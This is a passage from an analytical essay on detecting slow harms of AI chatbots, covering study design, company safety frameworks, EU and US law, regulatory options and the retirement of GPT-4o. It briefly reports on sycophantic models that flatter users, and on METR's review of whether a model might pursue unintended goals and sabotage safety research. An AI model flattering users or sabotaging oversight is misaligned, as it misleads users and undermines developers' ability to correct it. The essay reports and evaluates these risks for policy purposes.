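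### Models that change during the study

A twelve-month study of a chatbot may cover several versions of it. Suppose one version raises users' loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, and its replacement halfway through the year lowers it by 0.1. If the effects average out over the year, researchers will report a rise of 0.05 and might conclude that the product is nearly harmless, missing the harm done by the first version.

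The delay between collecting and publishing data makes this worse. The emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues appeared in May 2026, but its surveys ended in January 2025, before OpenAI released the unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It therefore cannot show how that version or any later one affected people.

Researchers could partly account for model updates during a study by running the same test conversations on every new version and scoring its warmth, sycophancy and readiness to give answers away. Willett's group did something similar when it updated its food database as manufacturers changed their recipes. Phone logs would show which version each participant used and when. The study could then estimate the effects of traits such as warmth or flattery, which outlast any single model.

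When an update suddenly makes a model less flattering, researchers can also compare the change in its users' mood with the change among people using other products over the same period. But an update often changes several things at once, so it may be impossible to tell which one affected mood.

### Too few people without exposure

The AI Century Study and any similar cohort will have trouble finding non-users. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Jed Foundation survey in which 90% of students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. The students came from schools already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so the national figure may differ. But in another survey OPB describes, nearly three-quarters of children had used a chatbot by age 13.

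A study is most efficient when half of its participants are exposed. If a share f is unexposed, the total number of people it needs is multiplied by roughly

1 / [4f(1 − f)]

If 10% of participants are unexposed, the study must be about 2.8 times as large as one with equal groups, rising to nearly 13 times as large if only 2% are unexposed.

The remaining non-users also become less typical. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Among teenagers, non-users may increasingly be those with very strict parents or no phone, and either could affect their mental health.

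The proposed study could miss early harms because it starts with teenagers who already use chatbots. If chatbots trigger depression in some children within months of first use, many of those children would have a diagnosis by the ages of 13 to 17, and the study would exclude them. It would then follow mainly users who had not been harmed. To avoid this, researchers would have to recruit children before they first use a chatbot. For many, that means before the age of nine, since nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 have already tried one.

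Population studies can also compare people who use chatbots for different purposes. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that almost one in five adolescents have used chatbots for mental health advice. That leaves many who use them only for homework or entertainment. Comparing these groups could reveal a harm from confiding in chatbots, but not a harm that all users share.

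### Effects on people who don't use AI

Most statistical methods assume that one person's exposure does not affect another's outcome. This is often false with AI assistants. If a girl's friends start confiding in chatbots instead of her, she may become lonelier even if she never uses one herself.

Suppose that when most pupils at a school use chatbots this way, everyone's loneliness score rises by 3 points because they spend less time together, and each user's score rises by another point. A study that compares users with non-users at that school will find a difference of 1 point. A study that compares its users with pupils at a similar school without chatbots will find a difference of 4. Like the first comparison, paying a few individuals to give up AI, as Zhao's team did, would miss most of the harm.

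Benefits can spread in the same way. If a doctor who uses AI catches more cancers, patients who never use it themselves live longer, and a comparison between personal users and non-users would miss that benefit too.

The remedy is to compare whole communities, as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges. It costs a lot of statistical power, because people in the same community resemble one another and each extra person adds less information. The number of participants needed is multiplied by

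1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people studied in each community and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 200 pupils from each school and a ρ of only 0.01, the study needs about three times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually.

Some ambient exposure extends beyond any school or city, since a single update can reach the whole world on the same day. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing countries with different rules. Exposure would vary more between countries, but countries also differ in their schools, incomes and health care, so the results would be harder to interpret.

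### False alarms and the cost of confirming them

A system that watched for many possible harms would often raise the alarm when nothing was wrong. Suppose that researchers track 100 outcomes, from sleep to exam results, and that AI use truly affects five of them. With 80% power, they will detect four of the five on average. Each of the other 95 has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which gives

95 × 0.05 = 4.75

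or about five. Fewer than half of the nine or so alarms would be real, and nothing in the results would show which ones.

Researchers can reduce false alarms by pre-registering their study, which means publicly stating the main outcomes and the analysis before they see the data. This also stops them from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking. Alternatively, they can test every alarm again on new people, or demand stronger evidence for each outcome from the start. The table shows what each approach would achieve on average:

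| Approach | Real effects found, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 outcomes once | 4.0 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Pre-register 10 outcomes, including 4 of the 5 real ones | 3.2 | 0.3 | 91% |
| Test all 100, then repeat the test for each alarm | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |
| Test all 100 with a significance level of 0.05% | 1.2 | 0.05 | 96% |

Every approach that removes false alarms also misses more real harms. The strict significance level misses almost four of the five real harms unless the study is about 2.4 times as large. Pre-registration works well only if researchers choose the right outcomes. If the early trans fat researchers had pre-registered total cholesterol and looked at nothing else, they would have confirmed their mistake. It therefore makes sense to keep watching the other 90 outcomes, but treat any alarm among them as a lead for the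 next study.

These calculations cover only errors due to chance. Confounding can produce the same false alarm in study after study, so a replication is more convincing if it uses a different design, such as a holdout experiment to check a finding from a cohort study.

These studies take years. The ABCD Study (2026) releases new data once a year, after removing personal details, correcting errors and having statisticians review the results. If researchers recruited a cohort of teenagers in 2027, followed them through 2028 and prepared and analysed the data in 2029, they would have a first result at the end of that year. A replication that started then and took as long would finish at the end of 2032. If the harm were real and caused 250,000 extra cases of depression a year, as in the example at the start, another 750,000 cases would occur during the replication. But if the first result were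 a false alarm, waiting for the replication would prevent a useful product from being withdrawn needlessly.

Researchers could avoid the extra three years by recruiting two cohorts at once and using the second to test whatever they found in the first. But they would have to pay for both before knowing whether there was anything to confirm.

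## Who decides that an AI assistant is safe, and who can force a change

A company that makes an AI assistant usually judges for itself whether the product is safe to release, as food companies do under the GRAS exemption. Three leading developers have published the procedures they follow. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). OpenAI published its framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

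### Self-assessment in food and in AI

| | Food under GRAS | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges safety? | The manufacturer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Whom does the company tell? | Nobody, unless it chooses to | Its board, its trust and, every three to six months, the public | Regulators and the public, as the law requires | Governments, if it finds a serious risk it has not dealt with |
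| Who picks outside reviewers? | The manufacturer or its consultant | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | OpenAI, if it consults any | Google DeepMind, where it thinks them appropriate |
| Is the evidence public? | Mostly, but the company's own conclusion can stay private | In a redacted report | In summaries | In summaries |
| What follows an adverse finding? | The company can keep selling unless the FDA acts | The same two people make the final decision | No release until OpenAI judges the risk acceptable | No release until Google DeepMind judges the risk acceptable |

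Anthropic's policy has the most detailed rules on outside review. Reviewing organisations must have no financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers must have no close personal relationships with its staff. Few GRAS panels would have met that standard. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review (Anthropic, 2026). At least 200 employees also see the full risk report and can object if the public version is misleading.

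But a review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one or a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress, and it must be so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Evidence that a chatbot was making its users lonelier would not by itself trigger a compulsory review.

The other two companies promise less. OpenAI "may" seek outside opinions, and Google DeepMind involves outsiders where "required or appropriate". A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

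AI companies publish their procedures and much of their reasoning, whereas a food company can conclude that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without disclosing that it has done so. But the legal test for GRAS is stricter, because a food company loses the exemption if experts stop agreeing that its ingredient is safe. An AI company does not need outside experts to agree with it, and its assistant has no comparable legal status to lose.

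### What outside reviewers have achieved

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on whether a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend and cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

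Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not look for evidence the company had left out of it.

METR had much greater access for its next assessment, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's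 models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR had been more critical earlier in the year, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. That revision would correct the report without changing the product, and Anthropic's policy does not oblige it to restrict a model after such a finding.

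All these reviews concerned catastrophic risk. METR did not assess whether Claude made its users lonelier or worse at mathematics. A review of those questions would need psychologists and epidemiologists as well as AI experts.

### The slow harms that companies track

None of the three frameworks covers emotional dependence or loss of skill. Anthropic's covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses other harms through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society, including the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations.

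The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, included persuasion as a tracked risk, graded from low to critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with it through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version as a whole.

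OpenAI brought the risk back under another name in May 2026, when it included "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework. That framework is meant to satisfy the European code of practice, which requires companies to assess this risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has not set risk tiers for manipulation, though it has for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for slow harms, which no test before release could fully reveal, but the monitoring has to be designed to detect them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

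In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, so that severe harm is likely. To test for this, the company's researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to explicit steering by a model, less explicit steering or no AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2026). Similar experiments could test for loss of skill if participants also had to work without the model.

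Both companies are mainly concerned with people who deliberately use a model to manipulate others. That includes propaganda campaigns, but it does not clearly include the sycophantic update of April 2025, which OpenAI released without intending to manipulate anyone. Google DeepMind also cites the slower pace of harm from manipulation as a reason not to require the most expensive protection against theft of the model. The slower pace gives society more time to respond only if somebody notices the harm.

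The definitions of severe harm also suit accidents better than diffuse harms. OpenAI's example is a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Trans fat probably killed thousands of Americans a year, but it would not have qualified because those deaths were not a single incident.

Chalkidis and Søgaard ran a keyword search on the technical documents of seven families of AI models, published between 2022 and 2025, and found far less about addiction and deskilling than about hate speech, dangerous content or factual errors. They suggest that companies prioritise risks that the law already covers, that might put customers off, or that are easy to recognise in a single piece of text, but acknowledge that this explanation rests heavily on their own perception. A keyword search also cannot measure how much work a company does on a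 risk. For example, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests of new models.

### What European law allows

The EU AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers over AI assistants. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and it requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include large-scale damage to public health or society as a whole. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine a company and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

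Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code includes public mental health as an example of what might be at risk. Emotional dependence could therefore count as a systemic risk, but the company makes the first judgement about whether it does.

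Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, calls harms of this kind a blind spot in European law. The laws target illegal content, defective products and identifiable injuries to individuals, and are poorly suited to harms that build up from many small, lawful influences. The ban on manipulation covers specific practices that cause significant harm, and labelling a text as AI-generated does not stop it from influencing people. Product safety law covers mental health, but in practice only when the harm is concrete, immediate and clearly caused by the product.

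The board also points out that no single authority is responsible for these harms. Market inspectors deal with products and platform regulators deal with online services, but nobody has a clear duty to look for slow effects on society. The board wants regulators to apply existing laws more fully and to have better access to data. It does not propose a new law.

The board's account of the legal gap is convincing, though the Commission's powers over systemic risks may reach further than the board suggests. The evidence that the gap causes harm is weaker. It comes largely from experiments with social media, not AI assistants, and the board acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size of effects such as filter bubbles. The gap exists partly because restricting lawful influence can threaten free expression. In the board's comparison, China has the most power to intervene against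 lawful content it considers harmful, but it uses that power without due process or individual freedoms.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being, so a study of emotional dependence could qualify.

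The Act was not written with chatbots in mind, but it can apply to one built into a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how the social network X had deployed its chatbot, Grok. A standalone assistant is harder to classify. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. But designating the search feature might not give researchers access to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web, including many about loneliness or homework.

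### What American law allows

No general US law requires a company to prove that an AI assistant is safe before releasing it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That is about as long as the longest trials of how chatbots affect loneliness, so it would leave no time to study slower effects. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

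The US government has shown it can force a company to withdraw an AI model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. But export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests, not users' mental health or skills.

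The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices and demand company records. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC does not have to share what it learns with researchers.

Some states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires similar reminders for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often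 they referred users to crisis services.

These rules may help in a crisis or during a very long session. They will do little for someone who talks to a companion for half an hour every night for five years, because no session will last long enough to trigger a second reminder. The Californian reports will count crisis referrals, but not people who gradually stop seeing their friends.

Other American laws focus on catastrophes, partly because companies did so first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' own safety frameworks were a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the EU AI Act. If the companies had included deskilling in their early frameworks, legislators might have included it too.

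### Six possible responses

Regulators do not have to choose between doing nothing and banning a product. They could start with cheap measures that produce evidence, and require stronger evidence for more disruptive ones. The following triggers are suggestions, not existing law:

| Response | Possible trigger | Main danger of acting too early |
|---|---|---|
| Notification: the company reports its versions, features and numbers of users | Very wide use, without any evidence of harm | Paperwork that nobody reads |
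| Disclosure: the company publishes the results of standard tests | A plausible mechanism and one sound experiment | Misleading comparisons between companies |
| Data access: researchers study records from users who agree | A randomised trial in which an early marker changes | Loss of privacy |
| Required holdout: some users keep an older version or go without a feature | A suspected harm that existing data cannot confirm or rule out | Some users miss an improvement |
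| Changed default: the company alters a feature's standard setting | A replicated harm from that feature | A replacement that does more damage |
| Withdrawal: the company removes the product | A serious, replicated harm that no change of settings can fix | Lost benefits and distress among dependent users |

Notification would cost little, judging by the FDA's estimate of about $2,070 for a streamlined food notice. A threshold such as the Digital Services Act's 45 million users would exempt small developers. The notices should record when each version was in use, so that researchers could later determine which versions people had been exposed to.

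Sycophancy already meets the trigger for disclosure, since several experiments have shown that flattering models can affect people's judgement. Companies would need to use the same test, because otherwise a company that looked hard for problems could appear more dangerous than one that did not. They would also need to compare each new model with one at least a year old, so that small increases in sycophancy could not build up unnoticed.

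The French and American trials on loneliness meet the trigger for data access because both found changes in how much time people spent with others. But researchers would need more than company records, which cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on those records to studying the effects of smoking using data only from people who buy cigarettes. Approved researchers should therefore be able to link consenting users' records to their answers on surveys that non-users also complete. Regulators should collect intimate conversations only if they can protect them.

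A required holdout could be quite small. By the formula used earlier for loneliness trials, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes

n = 15.7 / 0.05² = 6,280

people in each group. If only one in five answers the survey, the company has to hold the feature back from about 31,400 users, or roughly one in 38,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion. They should have agreed to take part and be free to leave. The company could use the same method to measure a benefit, so it might welcome the result.

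For young students, a changed default might be to give hints before answers. In the Turkish school trial, almost exactly this change largely prevented the loss of learning. Another trial should confirm that result with current models before a regulator imposes the change everywhere. If schools adopted the new setting at different times, in random order, researchers could also learn whether it worked outside the trial. The evidence on slow changes in belief is too weak for a regulator to require any particular default.

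Changing a default can also make things worse, as when a manufacturer replaces trans fat with a highly saturated oil. In the British trial of chatbot warmth, attachment peaked at a moderate setting, so a rule requiring companies to halve the warmth of their warmest chatbots could strengthen attachment. A very cold assistant might drive lonely users to a less careful company, or to a model they can download and run themselves, which no regulator could monitor or update.

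### When acting early does more harm than good

Suppose that a chatbot feature may be causing 250,000 extra cases of depression a year. Changing the default would prevent half of those cases if the harm is real. But it would also make the chatbot less comforting to people who benefit from it, and so lead to 50,000 other cases whether the harm is real or not. Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent all 250,000 cases but lead to 200,000 others. If p is the probability that the harm is real, changing the default does more good than harm when

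p × 125,000 > 50,000

or when p is above 40%. Withdrawal does more good than harm when

p × 250,000 > 200,000

or when p is above 80%. In the earlier example of false alarms, a single alarm was real 46% of the time and a replicated one 93%. A single alarm would therefore justify changing the default but not withdrawing the chatbot. Even after replication, changing the default would prevent about 66,000 cases a year on balance and withdrawal only about 32,500.

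With different figures, withdrawal could be the better choice, and regulators will rarely know the figures this precisely. But the example shows why they should compare a measure with the alternatives, not just with doing nothing. It also shows that a product's benefits matter as much as its harms, because a regulator that has measured only the harms cannot tell whether a ban would help.

The calculation leaves out how easily people could undo a mistake. A company can reverse a bad default within days, but a child who has fallen behind in algebra may take years to catch up. That is a reason to change a setting on weaker evidence than the calculation alone would require. It is a much weaker reason to withdraw the assistant, because users may not easily recover from that either.

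### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI made so sycophantic in April 2025, had devoted users. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 without advance notice. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a companion. The loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest.

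OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share of the 800 million people who had been using ChatGPT each week would be about 800,000 people. Rowe and colleagues found similar grief on Reddit over other discontinued companions.

These posts show that some people were distressed, but not how many or for how long. People who felt relieved or soon forgot the model had little reason to post. Some users may have been better off without a model that flattered them. In the American trial, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but they had volunteered to stop and knew they could go back. Nobody has run a similar trial with people who are deeply attached to a chatbot and lose it against their will. These users are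 the most likely to suffer when a chatbot is withdrawn, and may also be the most harmed by using it.

A gradual exit would start by closing the product to new users, so that no more people become dependent on it. If 10% of the remaining users then left each month, 800,000 users would fall to about 226,000 after a year. Those still using it would probably be the most attached, so the company would have to help them and not just wait for them to leave.

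The company should announce the final date months in advance and keep to it unless new evidence shows that the withdrawal is doing serious harm. While the old model is still available, people should be able to save their conversations and try the replacement. The company should also tell users where to find human support and have staff ready to respond to those in crisis. The British trial suggests that making the old model gradually colder, instead of switching it off, might increase users' attachment during the change, so the company should test that approach on a small group first.

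People who depend on an assistant for a skill need a different kind of help. A hospital giving up its colonoscopy software, for example, could first have doctors practise without it under supervision and check their detection rates before the final date. Some uses may need a longer transition than others, just as the FDA gave manufacturers an extra year to replace partially hydrogenated oils in certain foods.

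If the company removed the product from randomly chosen groups of consenting users, one group at a time and a few months apart, researchers could compare users who had lost it with those who still had it to measure how much distress the removal caused and how long that distress lasted. The company could slow the remaining removals if the early groups did badly.
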